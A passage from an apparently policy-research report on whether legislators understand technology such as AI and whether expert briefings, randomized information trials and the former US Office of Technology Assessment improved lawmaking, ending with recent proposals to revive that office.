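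Governor Jared Polis signed the law with a letter asking legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. He objected that it made companies answerable for discriminatory results even if they had not intended them, and worried about the burden on the state's technology firms. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in spring 2025, and in a special session that August they postponed the law to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that relies more on notices and explanations.

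The main objections concerned cost, legal risk and the definition of discrimination. A legislator who knew exactly how a hiring model worked would still have had to decide whether an employer should be liable for unintended bias. The delays suggest, however, that members underestimated how hard the duties would be to carry out, and so misunderstood the rule more than the technology.

### What state legislators argued about

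Jacobson and colleagues examined the testimony, speeches and votes behind state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They found that legislators argued mostly about bias, burdens on business and who could inspect how the software worked.

A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias. A representative of the state's defence lawyers replied that the existing bail system was unfair and called the danger from algorithms theoretical. Others doubted that anyone could prove the software was unbiased. The sponsor, Greg Chaney, argued for transparency instead, complaining that there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor". The legislature dropped the bias requirement and unanimously passed a law opening the software's documents to the public, with no exception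 for trade secrets.

Chaney had identified a real technical problem. A risk score often cannot satisfy every statistical definition of fairness at once, so the amendment removed a duty that might have been impossible to meet. But the bill's technical help came from a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened. The group was central to drafting and amending the bill. Some sceptical members became more interested after hearing about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

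Illinois passed a law in 2019 requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. A House committee approved it without debate or witnesses. Two years later, legislators amended the law so that employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person had to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, called the amendment "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it. The original law passed easily partly because it was so narrow. It did not cover employers who used AI to screen written applications.

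Two Colorado bills drew different votes. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on discrimination in insurers' use of algorithms, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. The bill passed on party lines. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. The academics may have helped win Republican votes, but the second bill also differed in regulating schools and police rather than private insurers, and the companies opposing it were less organised. Two bills are too few to separate these explanations, and Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law.

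### Would better-informed legislators have written better law?

Knowing more about AI would not necessarily have helped legislators predict its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored earlier forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

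Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Todd had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

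These forecasts were made after the EU had settled its threshold, so they do not show what experts would have told its drafters, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. But they make it unlikely that legislators with an AI researcher's knowledge would have foreseen how quickly a numerical threshold would go out of date, so it would be unfair to mock legislators for missing what the specialists also missed.

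Expert advice was more useful for designing the laws. Specialists could see that a compute threshold would need updating without knowing how fast AI would progress, and by 2024 they had recommended that lawmakers plan for updates. The EU's drafters let the Commission change the threshold and apply the same rules to smaller models. California's legislators also knew their threshold would need updating, and kept that decision for themselves. More technical knowledge would probably have improved the EU's 2021 draft, but further briefing seems unlikely to have changed California's SB 53.

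The most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison came mostly from AI company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic. Legislators had good reason to distrust these forecasts, since optimism about AI attracts investors and can support a case for light regulation. A regulator with the power to move a threshold and test models below it would not have to decide in advance whether such forecasts were right.

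## Experiments that gave legislators information

Researchers have given randomly chosen legislators information about a current bill or subject and compared their behaviour with that of their colleagues. In these trials, the information changed what some legislators did, mostly on subjects that cause little conflict. None of the trials seems to have tested whether legislators understood a technical subject better afterwards.

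### Why researchers choose legislators at random

Researchers can easily find that better-informed legislators behave differently, but they have difficulty showing that information is the reason. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, gives an example from an unnamed Southern state, where legislators cosponsor a colleague's bill by publicly adding their names to it. House members who had served in the armed forces cosponsored 10.4 per cent of bills on veterans' affairs, compared with 5.4 per cent for other members. Veterans probably know more about these bills, but they probably also care more about them, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of interest.

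When researchers randomly choose which legislators to offer information, those legislators and the rest are similar on average in interest, party and prior knowledge. Information is therefore the likely cause of any later difference too large to be explained by chance. Researchers also don't have to find out what legislators knew beforehand. Zelizer found that legislators were more willing to accept information than to admit what they did not know. However, a trial can measure the effect of offering information without showing how much legislators absorbed.

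The trials also measured outcomes of very different importance. Suppose a biologist emails legislators evidence that a wider mesh in driftnets does not save dolphins. These results are in ascending order of importance:

1. A legislator opens the email.
2. The legislator comes to believe that the wider mesh doesn't work.
3. The legislator publicly opposes a bill that requires it.
4. The sponsor rewrites the bill.
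5. The resulting law saves more dolphins.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next.

### Opening an email about AI

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the largest trial on AI. In late 2021, the researchers and a non-partisan think tank emailed all American state legislators, about 7,300 people, to invite them to a webinar. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some messages contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral facts and linked to fact sheets. A control message only described the think tank and linked to its website.

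The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the control message, and expert information was equally effective. The increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 recipients had responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to a story.

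Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were as persuasive as expert information and seem to help legislators learn about a topic quickly. Clicks don't show either, since people may click out of curiosity or to see an argument they disagree with. The control message also gave recipients less to click on.

The Williams story, which did as well as evidence in the trial, is true and conveys the technical fact that the software can pick the wrong person and the police may believe it. It leaves out how often this happens, which a legislator needs to know to choose between a ban and an accuracy standard. The story is still useful if it leads the legislator to attend a webinar where someone explains error rates. The danger is that a misleading story might attract just as much attention, which the trial did not test. The result is good news for researchers who want to be noticed, but it leaves open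 whether stories or evidence have more influence on votes.

Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond, which suggests that the emails reached people who had something to learn. However, legislators in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions were also much more likely to respond, so email may help least in legislatures with the fewest other sources of advice.

### Changing a belief

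Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested whether American state and local policymakers change their minds when they see established expert findings. The survey covered three policy debates, and the research Lee cites concerns rent control, genetically modified crops and the spread of HIV through drug injection. Some of the findings suited Republicans and others suited Democrats. Lee compared officials who saw a finding with those who did not, and compared officials' answers before and after they saw one. In both comparisons, officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

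In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues found the published study "nearly perfectly replicable". That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show that the officials still held their new views a month later or that they acted on them.

Lee's result is surprising given the extensive research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) found it in survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, reported in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*. Respondents had to work out from a table of user satisfaction which of two service providers did better. When one provider was labelled public and the other private, politicians tended to misread the figures in favour of the sector they preferred. Giving them more evidence increased the influence of their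 prior views.

The results may differ because Lee told officials what experts had concluded, while the Danish politicians had to draw their own conclusion from the numbers, which left more room for wishful thinking. If that explanation is right, a committee that receives a company's raw accuracy figures for face recognition is more prone to motivated reasoning than one that receives an independent summary. But the studies also differed in country and subject, so this is only a plausible guess.

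Adam Thal's study of politicians and economic hardship also suggested that accepting a fact need not change a policy preference. A politician who opposes welfare spending on principle can accept a higher poverty figure and still oppose the spending. It is harder to keep supporting a wider mesh after accepting that it saves no dolphins.

### Fifteen minutes on four bills

Zelizer tested whether information changes what legislators do in public. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for the Southern state's Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs. He wrote one-page reports on 16 bills, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. For each of 76 House members, he picked four of the bills at random and discussed them with the member for about 15 minutes in total. He later checked which bills each member had cosponsored.

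Members cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had discussed with him and 8.1 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between members, Zelizer estimates the effect at 5.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of 1.6 to 8.4. Across 304 bill briefings, that comes to about 15 extra cosponsorships, or one for every five meetings.

Every member had a meeting, so a general liking for the intern or the caucus cannot explain the result. The briefings might still have worked just by drawing attention to particular bills among hundreds. Zelizer checked this by looking at bills that reached the floor, which members would have heard about anyway. The effect was about the same for these bills as for those that died in committee, which suggests that the content of the briefings mattered.

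One bill with a drafting error that the briefing criticised provides more direct evidence. The published percentages are consistent with 16 of 21 briefed members and 51 of 55 unbriefed members voting for it. At the unbriefed members' rate, 19 or 20 of the briefed members would have voted for it, so the gap is three or four people. Zelizer also singled the bill out after the trial, which makes a chance result more likely.

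Zelizer finds it reassuring that members held back from a flawed bill, but the sponsor had corrected the error between the briefings and the vote. Some members may therefore have withheld their support because of a fault that no longer existed, in which case the briefing left them worse informed than colleagues who never had one. They may also have distrusted the bill because of the original error.

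The briefings increased cosponsorship mainly among members who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. This may reflect motivated reasoning, but it could also happen if the briefings persuaded all members equally. Suppose members cosponsor a bill when their support for it reaches 70 on a scale of 100, and a briefing raises everyone's support by 10 points. A member who starts at 65 will sign and one who starts at 20 will not, and cosponsorship records will not show that support rose equally in both.

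### How the effect spread

Most members shared an office suite with a colleague. In 2016 Zelizer ran a similar trial, with 81 members and 16 new bills, to test whether briefing one member affected their suitemate. This table combines the two years and shows the estimated increase in cosponsorship, in percentage points, compared with cases where neither member was briefed. Standard errors are in brackets.

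| Bills | Only the member briefed | Only the officemate briefed | Both briefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 4.5 (1.9) | 3.5 (1.6) | 11.8 (2.9) |
| 17 that failed in committee | 5.2 (2.2) | 0.3 (1.9) | 9.5 (3.6) |
| 15 that reached the floor | 3.4 (3.3) | 8.6 (2.9) | 13.9 (5.0) |

Overall, briefing a member's officemate had nearly 80 per cent as much effect as briefing the member. Zelizer later told the Niskanen Center that the figure was about 60 per cent. Both percentages come from dividing one uncertain estimate by another, so it is safest to conclude only that a good part of the effect spread to officemates.

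The effect apparently spread only for bills that reached the floor, which makes sense if members ask a colleague for advice when they are about to vote. But the last row implies that hearing about a bill from an officemate had a larger effect than hearing about it from the person who had researched it, which is hard to believe and is probably partly chance. Officemates had also usually chosen each other, often as friends from neighbouring districts, so the effect may spread less easily between other pairs of legislators.

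The 2016 trial also shows that random selection can produce unbalanced groups in a small sample. By chance, the briefings that year covered too many bills that were popular anyway. Without adjusting for this, a briefing appeared to raise cosponsorship by 16.7 points. With the adjustment, Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, puts the effect at 4.4 points, with a standard error of 3.7. That is close to the 2015 estimate but would not be convincing evidence of any effect on its own.

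### When the information comes from a lobbyist

In the 2016 trial, an advocate for a veterans' interest group briefed some members. These briefings raised cosponsorship by only 0.7 points, with a standard error of 3.6. Members may have trusted the caucus more than the advocate, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the caucus's briefings worked better.

Later trials strengthen the case that lobbyists' expertise has little effect. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. Lobbying may still be useful, because lobbyists normally choose whom to approach and often concentrate on allies, while the experiments selected legislators at random. Lobbyists can also influence a law in other ways, such as by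 supplying a draft of the bill, as a bail insurers' group did in Idaho.

Talking to colleagues may do more to win over opponents. In another of Zelizer's trials, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly drawn bills at its meetings. Support for those bills rose, and cosponsorship rose most among members outside the sponsor's party. Before the discussions, members were less likely to support the other party's bills than their ideology would predict, perhaps because they were less sure what those bills would do. Discussion nearly eliminated this gap.

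All these trials avoided bitter disputes, partly for ethical reasons. Zelizer chose subjects with broad support so that the research would be unlikely to change the law or harm the public. As a result, the evidence is weakest for the contested bills on which information might matter most.

Legislators may also respond more readily to political information than to technical information. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson gave half of the 70 members of New Mexico's House the results of a poll of their districts on a spending proposal. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that these members were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Members could use the poll results without knowing anything about public finance.

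### Research language on social media

Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, ran a much larger trial during the Covid-19 pandemic. They randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive research summaries by email, and 1,016 to receive nothing. They made the first group larger because withholding information from more people in a crisis seemed unethical. For about a year, they sent the first group and their staff one or two emails a week, each with a short fact sheet and an offer to answer questions.

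The outcome was the number of the legislators' own social media posts about Covid-19 that contained any of about 200 phrases associated with research, such as "data shows". The emailed group produced 24 per cent more of these posts than the control group, with a 95 per cent range of 4 to 48 per cent. The absolute difference was small. Legislators in the emailed group averaged 1.59 of these posts over 16 months, compared with 1.36 in the control group, and about 70 per cent of all the legislators had none.

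Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that misreported a study would count as much as one that explained it well. The emails also seem to have changed which research terms legislators used. Posts about statistics and data rose by 67 per cent, while posts about producing new knowledge fell. The abstract reports a fall of 31 per cent, but the ratio in the results, 0.31, means a fall of 69 per cent. Perhaps legislators who regularly received research felt less need to call for more of it, or perhaps the fall occurred by chance in a rarely used category.

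Another trial did look at accuracy, but it used a warning instead of a briefing. Before the 2012 elections, Nyhan and Reifler sent randomly chosen legislators in nine states letters about the damage fact-checkers could do to their reputations. *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) reports that fact-checkers and others later questioned these legislators' accuracy less often. The legislators may have checked their facts more carefully or made fewer checkable claims.

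### Changing the text of a bill

The emails to state legislators grew out of a more intensive programme in the US Congress. Its designers tested it on 96 congressional offices in 2019 and published the results in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021). Offices in the programme first met a team member to discuss what they needed to know about child and family policy. The team then matched them with researchers, trained the researchers to work with Congress, and arranged meetings. The researchers could write fact sheets, give briefings or comment on draft bills. Control offices received only publicly available resources.

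Over the next six months, the team checked every child and family bill from these offices for language about research. The main result was that 23 per cent more of the offices in the programme introduced at least one bill citing research, which is easy to misquote as 23 per cent more such bills.

Even the 23 per cent figure is ambiguous, because Crowley and colleagues' wording could mean either percentage points or a relative difference. The published percentages imply that 60 of 92 offices introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were equal in size, a gap of 23 percentage points would mean shares of about 77 and 54 per cent, a difference of roughly 2.4 standard errors. A relative difference of 23 per cent would mean shares of about 72 and 58 per cent, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The trial is therefore promising evidence but not conclusive.

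The definition of research language was also broad. It covered citations of findings, which a sponsor could add to a bill after learning something from a researcher, and calls for new studies, which a sponsor could add to postpone a decision.

In an accompanying survey, aides in the programme rated research 7 per cent more highly as a way of understanding issues. They did not rate it more highly as a direct basis for designing policy, even though their offices were more likely to put it in bills. One explanation is that researchers suggested the bills' wording and aides accepted it without changing their views on how policy should be made.

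However, *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot in which ten congressional offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers or analysis. Offices that kept making requests presumably found some of the answers useful, which clicks on an email cannot show.

### Making a better law

None of these trials showed that information led legislators to pass a better law. Crowley's team found that juvenile justice bills that mentioned scientific study designs were 65 per cent more likely to leave committee, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*. This finding did not come from an experiment, and sponsors with skilled staff may both cite more research and know how to get a bill through committee. A bill that cites research can also pass without doing any good.

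Federal funding for DARE, an American school programme that aimed to keep children off drugs, had risen to more than $10 million a year by 2002, although studies in the previous decade had found that the original programme did not prevent drug use (Scott 2024, *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*). A briefing would count as improving the law only if it led legislators to stop funding such a programme sooner, or to choose one that worked.

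In a Brazilian experiment, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2019). Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The policy was cheap and had already worked elsewhere. A mayor could also adopt it without winning a vote, whereas a legislator who learns about an effective policy still has to persuade a majority.

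Trials on individual legislators rarely show an effect on laws. Zelizer briefed only some of the members who considered each bill. This was a good way to measure effects on individuals, but it could not show whether a bill would have done better or worse if every member had been briefed. Researchers would have to randomly assign whole bills, committees or legislatures to find that out, and there are few committees or legislatures to choose from.

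### The missing test of understanding

The Danish experiments came closest to measuring understanding, because the question about the table had a right answer. But the subject was not technical, and the experiments tested how politicians read new figures rather than what they had learned from an expert. The other trials recorded clicks, opinions, posts, signatures, votes and bill text, all of which can change without any gain in understanding. For example, a member may cosponsor a bill because a trusted caucus took the trouble to explain it.

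No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have filled the gap. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, a recent evaluation in Texas, surveyed researchers rather than legislators about their knowledge before and after a training course. The researchers' average rating of their own knowledge of ways to support a legislative office rose from 3.2 to 4.2. The evaluation had no randomly chosen control group and did not test whether the legislators they later advised learned anything.

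A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could brief a random half of the members' aides before a bill on encrypted messages reached committee, then test all the aides on what the company carrying the messages can read. They could also ask the aides to find the clause in the bill that depends on the answer. Persuading aides to take the test would be harder, but anonymous results and a promise to brief the control group afterwards might help.

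## The Office of Technology Assessment and what followed its closure

Researchers have run trials of emails, briefings and meetings with experts, but nobody has tested a permanent technical office by giving one to randomly chosen legislatures. The closest available evidence is the history of the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995.

### How the office worked

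In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that nearly all the government's scientists answered to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes a 1963 speech by Senator Edward Bartlett, who said committees were taking advice on research programmes from "the very scientists who will spend the money".

Congress put the new office under a board of six senators and six representatives, with each party holding half the seats. A committee chair or the board could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. A committee's senior minority member could ask for a study through the chair. Other members could not commission studies, so the office mainly served committees.

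For each study, the staff hired contractors and convened a panel of outside experts from different backgrounds. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* notes that the assessments went through peer review and gave Congress several policy options. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and the office's publications averaged 100 to 300 pages.

The office had a budget of $21.3 million in 1995 and about 200 people, apparently including contractors. It published about 750 items in 23 years, or roughly 33 a year. At that rate, each would have cost about $650,000 in 1995. This average is crude, because the total includes both full assessments and short background papers, and the number published varied from year to year.

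The office listed options and left the choice to Congress. Jon Peha, an engineer who had worked for a House committee, contrasted this with the National Academies, whose expert panels usually agree on what Congress should do. Peha wrote that members often don't want to be told what to do and would rather see the advantages and drawbacks of each option. But listing options still involves value judgements, as the policy scholar Richard Sclove pointed out, because someone has to decide which effects matter and how to weigh them.

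### The acid rain report

In the early 1980s, Congress was debating whether sulphur from coal-fired power stations in the Midwest was acidifying lakes hundreds of miles away. The committees responsible for the Clean Air Act asked the office to study the problem. Its 1984 report explained what scientists knew and did not know, and estimated how the costs and risks would fall on different regions. It set out four approaches: cutting emissions, adding lime to damaged lakes, changing the research programme, and amending existing parts of the Act.

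A senator from a coal state and a senator from Maine could accept the same account of the chemistry and still choose differently among these approaches. The Brennan Center for Justice, in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), adds that the office's staff supplied modelling to help a House committee and a Senate committee understand the consequences of different provisions.

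In 1990 Congress passed a law that aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. The Brennan Center credits the office with having "guided the development of landmark legislation", which is probably too strong. The law came six years after the report, and changes in political leadership explain the timing better. President Reagan and Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader from coal-producing West Virginia, had opposed new controls. By 1989 George H. W. Bush, who wanted a law, was president, and George Mitchell of Maine had replaced Byrd. Economists and an environmental group contributed more than the office did to the law's best-known feature, a market in emission permits. The office's work probably still helped members see what each version of the bill would cost and who would pay.

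### The case for closing it

The most common complaint was that the office was slow. A Congress lasts two years, so a committee that requested an 18-month report on its first day would have only six months left to use it. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made". Defenders replied that staff gave briefings, testimony and memos before a study was finished. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, called the reports so timely that many were still useful in 2006, but this is better evidence that they were good than that they arrived on time. Delays also mattered less when Congress took even longer to act, as it did on acid rain.

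Critics also said that the office duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the 1995 spending bill in the House, argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do the same studies. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who sat on the office's board, replied that 58 per cent of the office's staff had doctorates in science and technology fields, while 4 per cent of the auditor's staff had a doctorate in any subject (quoted in Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*).

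Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut the office's budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved it into the Congressional Research Service. The House adopted a similar transfer, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two bodies had "quite different" purposes and methods and that a merger would harm the research service. The final law closed the office without a transfer. The committee's objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that the office duplicated the other agencies' work.

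The accusation of bias was mostly about missile defence. In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who judged a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles too unlikely to be a basis for policy. President Reagan had proposed such a shield a year earlier. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a paper accusing some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan, and government experts disputed Carter's physics. The office's director asked three analysts to review Carter's paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, which supports Carter's judgement. In the same paper, Heritage said the office's general quality controls were as careful as those of its sister agencies.

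Republicans had some reason to distrust the office, because Democrats controlled the House from the time it began work until 1995. But according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centrist Brookings Institution found in 1991 that members of both parties considered the office "highly credible", largely because it avoided taking firm stands on policy.

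Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the main scholarly history of the office, argues that neutrality was its safest strategy because it served committees and parties that wanted different things, and any of them could damage it. This contradicts the common view that experts who work for politicians end up taking sides. If Bimber is right, partisanship does not explain the closure. Neutrality may have made the office easier to close, because no faction depended on it for support. Bimber also found that the office had a less formal policy role than its sister agencies. Committees need the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of their bills, for example, but no bill had to wait for a technology assessment.

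The Republicans who won the House in 1994 wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending first. The office cost less than 1 per cent of the congressional budget, so closing it saved little, but abolishing a whole agency was a visible sacrifice. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, wrote at the time that the office "got lost in the dust" of the rush to downsize. The complaint that the office was slow had the most substance, but it was a reason to reform the office rather than close it. Budget politics and the office's weak position in Congress better explain why members abolished it.

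### What happened to expert witnesses

Using their records of congressional witnesses, Ban and colleagues found that committees invited fewer outside experts, such as professors, to hearings after the closure, so they did not replace the lost advice that way.

They used a method called difference-in-differences. Committees had relied on the office to very different degrees. Two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space and Technology, relied on it most, with 55 report requests between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee made one. If the closure mattered, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks should have changed more in the two heavy users than elsewhere:

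effect = change in the two committees − change in the other committees

Subtracting the change in other committees removes the effect of anything that influenced all committees equally, such as a general shift towards shorter hearings. The comparison runs from the 100th Congress (1987 and 1988) to the 106th. It also adjusts for each hearing's subject, whether it concerned a bill, whether a subcommittee held it, and the number of committee members. The table shows percentage-point changes since the 100th Congress, calculated from the published regression.

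| Congress | Other committees | Two heavy users | Difference | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101st (1989–90) | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.2 to +1.3 |
| 102nd (1991–92) | +1.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −3.5 to +4.3 |
| 103rd (1993–94) | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −1.5 to +2.8 |
| 104th (1995–96) | +1.0 | −3.5 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.2 |
| 105th (1997–98) | +1.1 | −0.6 | −1.7 | −3.4 to −0.1 |
| 106th (1999–2000) | +0.7 | −3.0 | −3.7 | −5.7 to −1.7 |

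Until 1995 the two groups changed similarly, which makes the comparison more credible. A gap then opened and was still there five years later. Before the closure, researchers made up 7.3 per cent of witnesses. Ban and colleagues describe the fall in that share as "at least" 24 per cent, a figure based on the smallest of the three later differences, 1.7 percentage points. The other two correspond to falls of about 63 and 51 per cent.

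But "at least" does not allow for sampling error. The true difference in the 105th Congress could have been almost zero, and more than half of the estimated gap arose because the other committees invited more researchers. If 7.3 per cent is the average for all committees, the percentages also overstate the fall for the two heavy users, because the regression suggests that they started with a share about four points higher than the others'.

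*Congressional Capacity and the Search for Specialized Information*, a chapter in Ban, Park and You's 2024 book on hearings, calls the decline in researchers testifying "stark". The estimates range from one fewer researcher in every six hearings to nearly one fewer in every two, with about ten witnesses at an average hearing. Even the larger decline would have been easy to miss without a large dataset.

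The result makes sense if in-house and outside experts work better together. An aide planning a hearing on acid rain could ask the office which chemists to invite and what to ask them. Without that help, the aide had to find the chemists alone, and Congress had also dismissed many aides. Ban and colleagues suggest that the staff cuts are one reason committees did not make up for the loss. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress turned more to the National Academies after the closure, but its use of them soon returned to the earlier level.

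### Whether the closure caused the fall

With only two heavily affected committees, the 95 per cent ranges in the table are probably too narrow. Ban and colleagues allow for similarities between hearings of the same committee, but the usual method for doing this becomes unreliable when so few committees are affected. A better check would repeat the calculation for every possible pair of committees (231 pairs, since their figures imply 22 committees) and count how many show a fall as large. If ten did, a fall that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred.

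Other changes in 1995 are a more serious problem. The new Republican majority also cut committee staff that year. The comparison removes the effect of those cuts only if they affected all committees equally, but committees that deal with technical subjects may need specialised aides more than others. The Brennan Center reports that the Science Committee lost nearly 45 per cent of its staff between 1994 and 2016, though that figure does not show how much of the loss came in 1995.

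Republicans also took over every committee chair that January. The Science Committee's new chairman, Walker, who later complained about late reports, may have wanted to hear from fewer academics. Energy and Commerce lost part of its jurisdiction, so the subjects of its hearings changed somewhat. The largest fall came in the 104th Congress, even though the office stayed open for the first nine months of it, which suggests that the staff cuts or the new chairs account for some of that fall. Walker left Congress at the start of 1997, but the gap did not disappear, so his preferences cannot be the whole explanation.

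The closure probably led the two committees to invite fewer researchers, but the study is stronger evidence for the combined effect of the 1995 changes than for the effect of the closure alone. Reversing the decline might require restoring committee staff as well as the office.

The study also counted invitations to testify, which don't show what members understood. Members may ignore researchers' testimony or use it to make speeches. The count could greatly understate what was lost when the office closed, because a witness speaks for a few minutes, whereas the office could spend more than a year working through a problem for a committee. No study seems to have tested what members or aides knew before and after the closure.

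Other claims about the harm done by closing the office rely on examples. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras along the Mexican border, which did not work properly. The Brennan Center blames a lack of in-house expertise and says the technical problems visible in 2007 apparently never came up in oversight. But in October 2007, Congress's auditors told a House committee about problems with the first section of the fence. Members received this warning without the office, so it is far from clear that keeping the office open would have stopped the project sooner.

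### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board, without passing a new statute. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the Senate removed it. Most supporters also want to change how the office works, and Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has introduced a bill to do so in each of the last four Congresses.

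| Congress | Cosponsors of Takano's bill |
|---|---|
| 116th (2019–20) | 50 Democrats and 1 Republican |
| 117th (2021–22) | 31 Democrats |
| 118th (2023–24) | 11 Democrats |
| 119th (2025–26) | 3 Democrats and 1 Republican when introduced |

More members may still sign the latest bill, so its total is not directly comparable with the others. But support had already fallen sharply before 2025. In the Senate, Republican Thom Tillis sponsored matching bills with a Democrat in 2019 and again in the 118th Congress (Office of Sen. Thom Tillis, 2019; Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján). Duffany reports that Tillis's staff said in 2025 that he did not plan to do so again.

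In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to begin rebuilding the office, arguing that this would help Congress take account of new technologies when it makes laws (Takano, Beyer and colleagues, 2025). The request was less than a fifth of the office's 1995 budget, which was worth $33.4 million in 2019 prices.

AI has since become the main argument for reviving the office. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) made that case in October, and on 29 October Takano and four colleagues introduced the latest bill, which would rename the body the Congressional Office of Technology. The only Republican among them was Jay Obernolte of California. In the announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Representative Sean Casten said he was confident about judging energy technologies but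 could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread altered genes through wild populations.

The bill is meant to address the old complaints. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. Opponents of revival say that GAO's technology team already fills the gap. The Federation of American Scientists responds in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and that the research service has to cover every subject quickly, while the new office would also produce longer assessments.

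Two weeks is enough time to explain how an AI company tests a model, but not to commission new modelling and have outside experts review it. The Office of Technology Assessment built its reputation on that slower work, and a small staff with a two-week deadline could easily neglect it. The staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. They would bring current knowledge, but someone who expects to return to an AI company has a reason not to offend it. Annual turnover would also make it harder for the staff to build lasting relationships with committees.

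Less ambitious proposals would not create a full office. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published outlines of two bills and invited members to sponsor them. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science and technology adviser. The leaders of the two chambers would jointly appoint the adviser for a renewable five-year term. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make the auditor's technology team permanent in law.

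Takano's bill specifies no funding, and Will noted that Congress had only about two months left to pass it. If the session ends in early January without a vote, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

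## Technology offices, auditors, fellows and AI institutes that advise legislators now

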